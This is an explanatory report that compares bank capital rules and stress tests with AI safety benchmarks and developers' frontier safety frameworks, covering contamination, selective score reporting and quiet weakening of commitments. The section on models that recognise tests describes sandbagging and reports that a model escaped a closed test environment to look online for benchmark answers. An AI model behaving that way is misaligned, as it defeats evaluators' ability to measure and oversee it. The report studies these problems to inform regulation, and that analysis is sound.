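The leverage ratio, a simple fixed measure that divides a bank's capital by its total assets and ignores risk weights, did better than risk-weighted capital at identifying the banks that would fail in the crisis. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, argued for it in a 2012 speech with Vasileios Madouros, *The dog and the frisbee*. They looked at about 100 large banks worldwide at the end of 2006. Banks that survived had significantly higher leverage ratios than banks that failed, but the two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

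For example, suppose two banks each have €1,000 billion of assets. The first has €30 billion of capital and reports risk-weighted assets of €300 billion. The second has €60 billion of capital and reports risk-weighted assets of €600 billion. Both therefore have a capital ratio of 10%. If each then loses 4% of its assets, or €40 billion, the first bank is insolvent and the second is not. The first bank's low risk weights may have been an honest judgment that its assets were safe, but it had much less protection if that judgment was wrong.

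Haldane's explanation is partly statistical. A large bank's internal models contain thousands of estimated quantities, but the historical data used to estimate them often cover only a few crises. A complicated model can fit those data very well and still predict badly. Just as a dog can catch a frisbee without solving the equations of flight, a regulator with little data may do better with a simple rule.

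The finding does not prove that the leverage ratio would work as well if it were a legal limit. Few countries outside North America enforced such a limit in 2006, so most banks in the sample had little reason to manipulate the ratio. Once a leverage limit is binding, a bank can earn more by replacing safe assets with risky ones, which is the same problem that fixed weights caused. AI regulators should be as cautious about a benchmark that predicted real harm well in research, because developers had less reason to influence the score before it affected their right to sell a model.

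### The Federal Reserve's secret models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has tried to avoid the faults of the mortgage test by changing its test every year and keeping much of it secret. It invents a severe recession, then uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose. The 2025 scenario had unemployment at 10% and house prices down by a third. If a bank's capital ratio would fall by four percentage points in the scenario, the bank needs roughly that much capital on top of the usual minimum, plus an amount for planned dividends.

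Banks still have some influence on the result. The Federal Reserve uses banks' internal credit ratings to project losses on loans to privately held companies, and their internal models to estimate losses on trading positions. A test designed by the supervisor can therefore still depend on figures from the company being tested.

For years the Federal Reserve described its models in general terms but did not publish them in full, because banks might use them to game the test. Suppose the official model predicts a 4% loss on a certain kind of office loan in a recession, while a bank's own staff expect 8%. A bank that can see the model has a reason to make more of these loans. If every large bank does the same, they will all be exposed to losses that the model underestimates. Banks might also stop investing in their own risk models and copy the official one.

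Banks objected that they could not plan for a requirement that changed unpredictably, or challenge errors in models they could not see. The secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to check the supervisor's work. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise the test, and industry groups sued it the same month to demand more openness. In 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them.

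On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board approved the final rules by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026), *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, and Bao's Chinese-language account, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Federal Reserve will now ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will base each bank's requirement on the average of the bank's last two results. If a bank's ratio would fall by three points in one test and five in the next, its requirement will reflect a fall of four points. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the year-to-year swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

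The new rules keep some protection against gaming. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. A bank that arranges its trades to withstand one shock could still do badly in the other.

Michael Barr, the board member who voted against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, called the test an increasingly hollow exercise that should no longer set capital requirements, according to Bao. He would rather have supervisors use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and make them fix problems. His argument resembles the case for auditing AI developers' own evaluations instead of setting a pass mark.

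All the large banks passed the 2026 test, then returned a record amount of money to shareholders. The test may have made banks strong, or it may have become too easy, and the pass rate doesn't show which. Yearly comments give the Federal Reserve a regular chance to update its models, which the mortgage regulator lacked. But every major change must now go through a public process, and the banks have more reason than anyone else to take part.

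An AI regulator could publish more about its tests than the Federal Reserve used to without giving away the answers. It could explain what a biology test measures, how the answers are scored and why it chose the limit, while keeping the questions secret. Explaining a test without giving away the answers is harder in banking, where a bank that knows the equations in the supervisor's model can work out which loans to make.

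### The 72.5% floor

Basel III lets banks use internal models for many loans but limits how far those models can reduce a bank's capital requirement. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets with its own models, then again with the official "standardised" weights. It must use the higher of its own total and 72.5% of the standardised one, a rule known as the "output floor".

The Basel Committee gives an example of a bank that calculates its risk-weighted assets as 76 using its own models and 140 using the standardised method. The floor is 72.5% of the standardised figure, so the bank must use 101.5. At the basic rate of 8%, it needs capital of 8.12 instead of 6.08, about a third more. If its own figure had been 110, the floor would have made no difference.

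The floor applies even if the supervisor hasn't proved that a model is wrong. This matters because approving and inspecting models takes a lot of work. In 2017 the European Central Bank started a review of banks' internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff, according to Behn and colleagues. A floor limits the damage from errors that such a review misses. Basel III also sets minimum values for some of the estimates that banks feed into the formula, and specifies in more detail how banks must produce them.

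But the floor brings back some of the trouble with fixed weights. Once a bank is below the floor, a new €100 million loan with a standardised weight of 100% adds €72.5 million to its risk-weighted total, whether the borrower's chance of default is 0.1% or 5%. The bank gains nothing more by understating that loan's risk, but it has a reason to choose the riskier borrower. The floor applies to the bank's total, so a bank above it can still understate risk in one portfolio if its figures elsewhere are high enough.

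Colliard warns that a floor could lead other banks to report less honestly. In his model, a limit that ignores reported risk mainly restricts the safest banks, which then lend less. Interest rates rise and lending becomes more profitable, so riskier banks not yet at the limit have more reason to use optimistic models to lend more. He prefers a formula that is less sensitive to what banks report. The result depends on his assumptions about competition and the cost of raising capital, but it shows that regulators need to consider how a floor affects the companies it doesn't bind.

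By 2026 the major economies had taken different approaches to the floor. The EU is phasing it in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030. At the 2026 level of 55%, the bank in the Basel Committee's example would have to use a total of 77, barely more than its own figure of 76. The UK plans to start applying the floor in January 2027.

The United States already had a stricter arrangement, roughly equivalent to a floor of 100%. Its largest banks must calculate their capital requirement with both internal models and standard weights, then use the higher result, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*. In March 2026, American regulators proposed to replace the two calculations with a single standardised one and abolish the approaches that rely on banks' internal models (Orrick, 2026). The plan was still a proposal in July, when the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are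 Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomed it.

Basel's rules let a country do without internal models. Without them, an American bank would have no internal result for a floor to limit. It could need more or less capital than a European competitor, depending on the standard weights that US regulators choose. Wilkes (2026) reported in May, in *Europe's next chore*, that the American decision leaves the EU with difficult choices about its own floor.

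## Can a fixed AI test be gamed?

Yes, a developer can improve its result on a fixed test without making its model any safer, and a score can mislead even if nobody intends it to. Secret questions, government testers and several tests of the same ability make gaming harder, but a model may still behave differently when it recognises a test. Tests that developers choose themselves have the same weaknesses.

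### The case for a common test

A common test makes models comparable. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, gave seven models from 2025 the same hacking test, CVE-Bench. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 66.7, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.6 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 scored 26.7. A common test also holds every developer to the same limit, costs little to enforce once it exists, and stops a developer from switching to a measure that makes its model look better after a bad result.

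Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a formal version of a fixed test for high-risk AI systems. A public authority would first decide how often a system may fail and under what conditions it must work. A statistical test would then estimate an upper limit on the system's true failure rate, without access to its inner workings. Anyone could repeat the test against the same published figure and either confirm the certificate or overturn it. Aviation already works roughly like this, with a limit of one failure per billion hours for critical functions such as flight control. The scheme is appealing because officials have to state publicly how much risk they accept, instead of leaving engineers to decide it in a report.

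Levy and Perl demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system. The method covers accidental failures but not deliberate attacks, which is a serious limit for frontier AI. Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests and it refuses them all. The tester can then be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind. But someone who wants a weapon doesn't choose requests at random, and can keep trying until one works.

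### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can really answer half of the questions in a subject, but 40 of the 100 questions on the test were in its training data. If it gets all 40 right and half of the other 60, it scores 70%.

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people post and discuss test questions, so the questions can easily end up in the training data by accident. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) considers this contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. It cites GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because some of the originals were in their training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026)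 argues that easy questions are more likely to leak than hard ones, which specialists often write under controlled conditions.

How leaked questions mislead a safety regulator depends on the type of test. In a test of dangerous knowledge, they raise the score and make the model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer has a reason to keep them out of the training data. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, leaked questions make it look safer, since a developer could train its model to refuse exactly those requests and score very well. Refusal tests therefore need more protection from leaks than knowledge tests do.

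### Choosing which score to report

A developer usually builds several versions of a model before release. If it can test them all and report only the best result, it benefits from luck as well as from real differences between the versions.

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by general quality rather than safety. Users enter a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

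To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap was within the margin of error, so a developer could have gained those places by luck. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulations suggest that testing more versions brings larger gains, but the paper's figures for how much larger are inconsistent.

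Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed their model to users less often than rival models. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend much on their judgment, although it tested only one pair.

With a pass mark, the same practice could decide whether a model goes on sale. The invented model with a score of 62% has about a 30% chance of scoring below the 60% limit on a fresh set of biology questions. If the developer tests five equally capable versions, each on its own fresh set, the chance that at least one scores below 60% rises to about 83%.

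Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to record every run, including failed ones, and to choose in advance which version will take the official test. It would also need to check that the tested model is the one on sale, which Chatbot Arena did not guarantee.

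### Training that fits the test

A developer that reports every score honestly can still train a model for the test instead of for the wider ability it is meant to measure. Singh and colleagues trained models with varying shares of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test of similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the training brought little benefit on other tasks.

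The equivalent in safety is a model that has learned to refuse requests worded like the ones in the test but still answers the same requests in other words. To measure how much wording matters, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, took 160 harmful requests from an established safety test and wrote 20 versions of each, changing the instructions and formatting around the request but not its meaning. They gave every version to 11 models and had another AI model judge the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between versions, and for one it varied by 20 points.

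The models were fairly small, and the study doesn't show that any developer had trained for the test. But it does show that a pass can mean little. To pass China's test, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, so a difference of five points could decide the result. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing several wordings and counting the worst result.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on benchmarks at all. They compare AI tests with car crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at 50, because engineers understand the physics, but no comparable theory predicts how an AI model will respond to a new request. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a failed test is still useful because it shows that the model can do something unsafe, such as give dangerous instructions.

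### What Moonshot's lower hacking score means

A developer can also lower a model's score by training it to be safer. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training to limit misuse. The company also tested a version trained without these cuts. The table shows the results on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

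| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

If a regulator had set the limit at 85%, the cuts would have turned a failing model into a passing one. Whether the released model is safer depends on what it is compared with. It solves fewer tasks than the version without the cuts, so the cuts probably had an effect. But it solves more than twice as many as K3, so anyone who switches from K3 gets a much better hacking tool. A rival open model already scores higher, so releasing this one may add less to the overall danger than its 81% score suggests.

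The score also doesn't show whether the model became worse at hacking in general or only at the kinds of task in Moonshot's test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, so it probably retains whatever K3 had learned about cyberattacks. Because the model is open, someone else could also train it further and restore some of what Moonshot left out. To judge the cuts, a regulator would need a hacking test that Moonshot did not design and some evidence of how easily further training reverses them.

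At launch, outsiders could not check the figures because Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company planned to release them by 4 November.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may sandbag, meaning do worse than it can, or be more careful than usual. Constantin reports that Moonshot's K3 escaped from a closed test environment in August 2026 and looked online for a benchmark's answers. K3 had presumably worked out that it was being tested.

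If formatting alone can move a safety score by 5 to 20 points, as in the experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues, other superficial differences between a test and ordinary use might too. The experiment did not measure whether models recognize tests, but it is a reason to take that problem seriously.

### Does the test measure the danger?

A test that no one games can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A driving exam with only written questions would have low construct validity, even if the questions never leaked.

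Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers argued that their benchmark was a valid measure, and only 16% used statistics to check whether differences between models might be due to chance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. When papers defined what they were measuring, almost half of the definitions were contested, particularly for concepts such as "harmlessness". The review left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which include many of the tests that matter for frontier safety.

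A narrower review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied on simple pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. On a pass-or-fail test that ignores severity, a model that gives one insulting answer can get the same score as one that gives one set of instructions for a weapon.

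Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting refusal rates for how often people make each kind of request. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests related to self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Hateful requests are also nearly three times as common, so the model would produce hateful content about six times as often as self-harm content. But this adjustment could be misleading by itself for catastrophic risks, because it gives little weight to rare requests, however severe the harm.

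*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study for European regulators. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and used an AI model to identify which of the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice each question tested. They had first checked the model against human experts on 597 questions and found substantial agreement. They then linked the abilities and tendencies to the four risks that every signatory must examine.

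| Risk in the EU code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading human oversight |

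The figure for manipulation is high because Prandi and colleagues counted every question that tested whether a model makes things up or shows bias toward it. Most of the questions under loss of control come from philosophy exams and test whether a model knows ethical theories, which is weak evidence of whether it would follow them. No question tested whether a model could copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

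The study does not rule out such tests, because it covers only six benchmarks, mostly popular ones. It leaves out specialised tests such as SecureBio's, even though the researchers' own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic use them. It does show that a regulator could not build a safety exam from the benchmarks developers cite most often. The regulator would have to commission new tests, as the European Commission is doing for biology.

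### Secret and changing questions

The most direct protection against contamination is to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Bean and colleagues recommend that every benchmark hold back some questions. Esposito and Zhang want the questions secret but the procedures public, so that outsiders can check how a testing body writes, scores and retires questions without seeing the current ones.

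Test questions are hard to keep secret, because a tester has to show them to the model. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer that runs its model on its own servers can collect every request that Chatbot Arena sends it. A developer could collect a regulator's secret questions in the same way. To prevent this, the regulator could use each question only once. It could also run the model on computers that the developer cannot monitor, but a developer may be reluctant to hand over its most valuable product.

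New questions also make scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 62% in spring and its successor scores 58% in autumn, the new model may be less capable, or the autumn questions may have been harder. Testers can reuse some of the old secret questions to check, but those may have leaked.

The cost of writing tests may also rise as models improve. Esposito and Zhang argue that only a few experts can write questions that are still hard for the best models, and that their time becomes more expensive as the questions have to get harder. A private company that writes a good test pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to invest too little. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend public funding.

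Even if the questions stayed completely secret, a developer could report only the score of its best model version, and a model might still detect that it was being tested.

### Tests run by governments

If a government body runs the test, the developer can no longer choose which run to report or which settings to use. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's K3 this way. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they measured how far the model got in exploiting each of 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. K3 did much worse than the leading American models but better than another Chinese open model. The testers also found that its safeguards did not block requests for help with hacking, which an ability score alone would not have shown.

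K3 is an open model, so the institutes could in principle test exactly what the public can download. With a closed model, they depend on the developer to provide the right version and explain how to get the best performance from it. Government testers who know a model less well than its developer does may underestimate what it can do. A government could ask the developer to run the same test, and could then investigate any large difference between the two results.

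### Several tests of one ability

Using several tests makes it harder to train for one of them, and can reveal when a test measures something narrower than its name suggests. In CAISI's results, Opus 4 scored well above OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on the hacking test CVE-Bench (66.7 to 42.2), but slightly below it on another hacking test, Cybench (46.9 to 49.5). A regulator that used only one of these tests would have ranked the two models differently depending on which it chose.

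The regulator then has to decide how to combine the results. An average can hide one alarming score. Requiring a model to pass every test avoids this but causes more false alarms. For example, if each of three tests wrongly fails an acceptable model 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, such a model will fail at least one test about 14% of the time. That error rate may be tolerable for a catastrophic risk, especially if a failure leads to closer examination instead of an automatic ban.

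Agreement between tests is reassuring only if they don't share a flaw. A model that recognises one artificial hacking exercise may recognise them all, and its scores would then be consistently low but wrong. Comparing the scores with records of ordinary use could expose some of these cases. But this works best for common behaviour, and a regulator can't wait for several attempted attacks to find out whether a test was accurate.

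## What do AI developers do when they choose their own metrics?

The leading AI developers define dangerous capabilities in words, then combine test results with expert judgment to decide whether a model has reached them. This has let them replace outdated tests quickly. But they have also loosened some commitments, and they often fail to identify what changed when they summarize a revision.

### Thresholds in words

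Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but none of them defines the danger as a score. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its frontier AI framework, sets one threshold for known types of weapon (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High level and a more dangerous Critical level. Google DeepMind sets the "critical capability levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* by working out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum abilities the model would need.

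| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a catastrophic weapon | Filters, access controls, constant testing of the safeguards, security against theft |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Equally strong protection over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
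| OpenAI, High | Meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Supply the minimum abilities for a foreseeable route to severe harm | Safeguards and a recommended level of security |

These definitions differ in whom the model would help. CB-1 concerns people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree, while OpenAI's High level concerns novices. A model that helps science graduates but not novices might therefore reach CB-1 without reaching High.

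Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It tried to in its first policy, in 2023. A year later it dropped the preset tests and required its staff to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold. It said that preset tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

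This approach depends heavily on judgment. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High even though it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice in this way, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later decided, again with some uncertainty, that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2 either.

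MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* found that the verdict on Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and test how much the model helps them. The model fell short on strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and reliable technical advice. To check that conclusion, a regulator would have to ask who the red-teamers were, what they tried and why they found the model's help inadequate, rather than look up a benchmark score.

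*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* points out that Anthropic added protections against new types of weapon anyway. It proposes warning levels below the main thresholds because developers now make many of their decisions before a model has clearly crossed one.

### What the reports leave out

Outsiders can assess such judgments only if developers describe their tests in enough detail. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three safety reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a list of the details readers need to interpret a chemical or biological test. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most cases, two of the three analysts scored each test separately and settled their differences with the third, and the companies had a chance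 to object.

Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one test in the three reports, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any test. All three companies left out sample questions, a full account of how testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, and what result would have proved their conclusions wrong. The last omission is the most serious for a regulator, because a developer that hasn't said what would change its mind can explain away almost any score.

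The study also shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology test with one correct answer per question, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio ran a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out later, but readers of its report would have missed a real increase in ability.

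Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the comparison and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the virology test. Anthropic reported results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but did not publish even a censored example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall or planning.

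These were among the most detailed reports of their time, and the companies wrote them before STREAM existed. Other companies disclosed less. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted more than ten chemical and biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and none for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. A report can also come out too late to inform the public. According to Fortune (2025), Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. The report that Reed and colleagues assessed is dated 27 June.

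A much larger study suggests that poor documentation is normal across AI testing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

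Errors are also hard to catch by comparing sources, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% cut-off in 94 of 181 cases. Most of these are ordinary capability tests, and the database may miss settings that a company published elsewhere. Still, a regulator that receives a developer's score without the settings cannot tell whether a disagreement comes from the model or from how it was tested.

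### Promises that depend on rivals

A metric matters little if the developer can change what happens when a model reaches the threshold. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause training a sufficiently dangerous model if its security was not yet good enough. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic replaced that promise with commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

Anthropic now promises to delay a very capable model, roughly one that can automate AI research, in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. The second promise would therefore not apply if even one of these competitors were careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information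 to tell whether either situation applies.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. It argues that if it paused and others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, although Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. It also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

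GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic must keep at least its current level of protection against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The new policy also requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Critics such as Americans for Responsible Innovation still see a wider retreat from safety commitments among the leading developers.

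OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its framework now lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the whole revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for minimising them, but the clause about other developers lets OpenAI loosen those requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, also found it "very unclear" how much assurance the new safeguards against misuse had to provide.

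Both policies let the least careful developer lower the standard for others. A common legal minimum would remove much of the justification for lowering it, since no company would have to fear that a rival was skipping the same precaution. Anthropic recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their arguments for safety are adequate.

Developers also choose which risks to measure. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is much the same danger.

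OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a separate document, its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and the other three risks that the EU code requires every signatory to cover. A regulator can apparently get a developer to measure a neglected risk without prescribing the test.

### Counting the quiet changes

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the most thorough scored comparison so far, rated twelve developers against 65 criteria. Each score applies only to the version of the framework that the raters read. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) asked what changes between versions and whether readers could learn of those changes from the developer's own account.

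Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the frameworks of the same number of developers, seven of which had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act or what had to follow. Zhu then checked whether the developer's changelog or announcement identified each material change.

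Developers' accounts of their revisions entirely omitted 118 of the 392 material changes in those revisions (30%). For another 134, the developers named the subject but not how it had changed. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it would review its framework, when it had gone from every six months to every twelve. Counting these vague notices as omissions raises the rate to 64%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

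The table gives Zhu's counts for the three leading developers. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Not identified at all | Not identified, or only vaguely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 15% | 56% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 31% | 67% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 24% | 57% |
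| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 41% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 11% | 48% |

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. That figure doesn't measure how much weaker the frameworks became overall, because it leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added and counts a minor reporting duty the same as a promise to pause. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but excluding them only lowers the figure to 70%.

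Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. They failed to identify 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings. But they left out the two kinds entirely at similar rates, 33% and 30%, so the difference is mainly that they described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about their motives. The people who write a changelog may be keener to describe what they have added. The evidence of an incentive is clearer for the German banks that understated their lending risk, because they did so most where it saved them the most capital.

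The exact percentages are uncertain because Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the repeat checks, and Zhu was the only person who reviewed the results. The models often disagreed about whether an announcement was clear or vague. Independent human coders would be especially useful because Anthropic is one of the companies under study.

### Better tests or weaker promises?

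Developers have good reasons to want control of their metrics. They can test a model before anyone outside knows it exists, and they have adapted or helped to build many of the tests in use. OpenAI, for example, rewrote a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols as open-ended questions, which are harder for a model to guess.

Developers can also act within days. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, confirmed that the model was Critical and announced its release with stronger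 safeguards. A government test might have taken longer to detect the danger, but it might have given someone outside the company a say in whether four weeks of extra work was enough.

A developer can also correct a bad requirement quickly. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that testing every three months had led staff to test often instead of thoroughly, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It extended the interval to six months. This may well have improved the tests, but it also meant that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for longer.

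Several other changes are easier to classify.

| Change | Effect | Did the company's account identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024: an argument for safety replaces preset tests | Better evidence, but harder to check | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2024: a general promise to pause becomes one to reduce interim risk promptly | Relaxation | No |
| OpenAI, 2025: safeguards may change if a rival is less careful | Relaxation | Yes |
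| OpenAI, 2025: access for outside researchers and governments becomes discretionary | Relaxation | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: a new threshold for manipulation | Tightening | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: the AI research threshold no longer gives a doubling of progress as an example | Harder to check | It said only that it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Anthropic, 2026: promises to pause become conditional on rivals | Relaxation | Yes |

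Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is harder to judge. In May 2026 the company reworded it "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks company policies, says the old threshold concerned assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, which seems a higher bar. A month later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but was below CB-2. The model might have crossed the old threshold. But Anthropic may also be right that the new wording describes the real danger better, since a lack of expertise could be what stops most teams.

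An outsider can at least see that the wording changed, because Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked. Anthropic does this for most revisions, but did not for its complete rewrite in February 2026. Google DeepMind published its April 2026 revision without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but the revision's changelog identified the largest share of changes of any account Zhu studied that lacked a redline.

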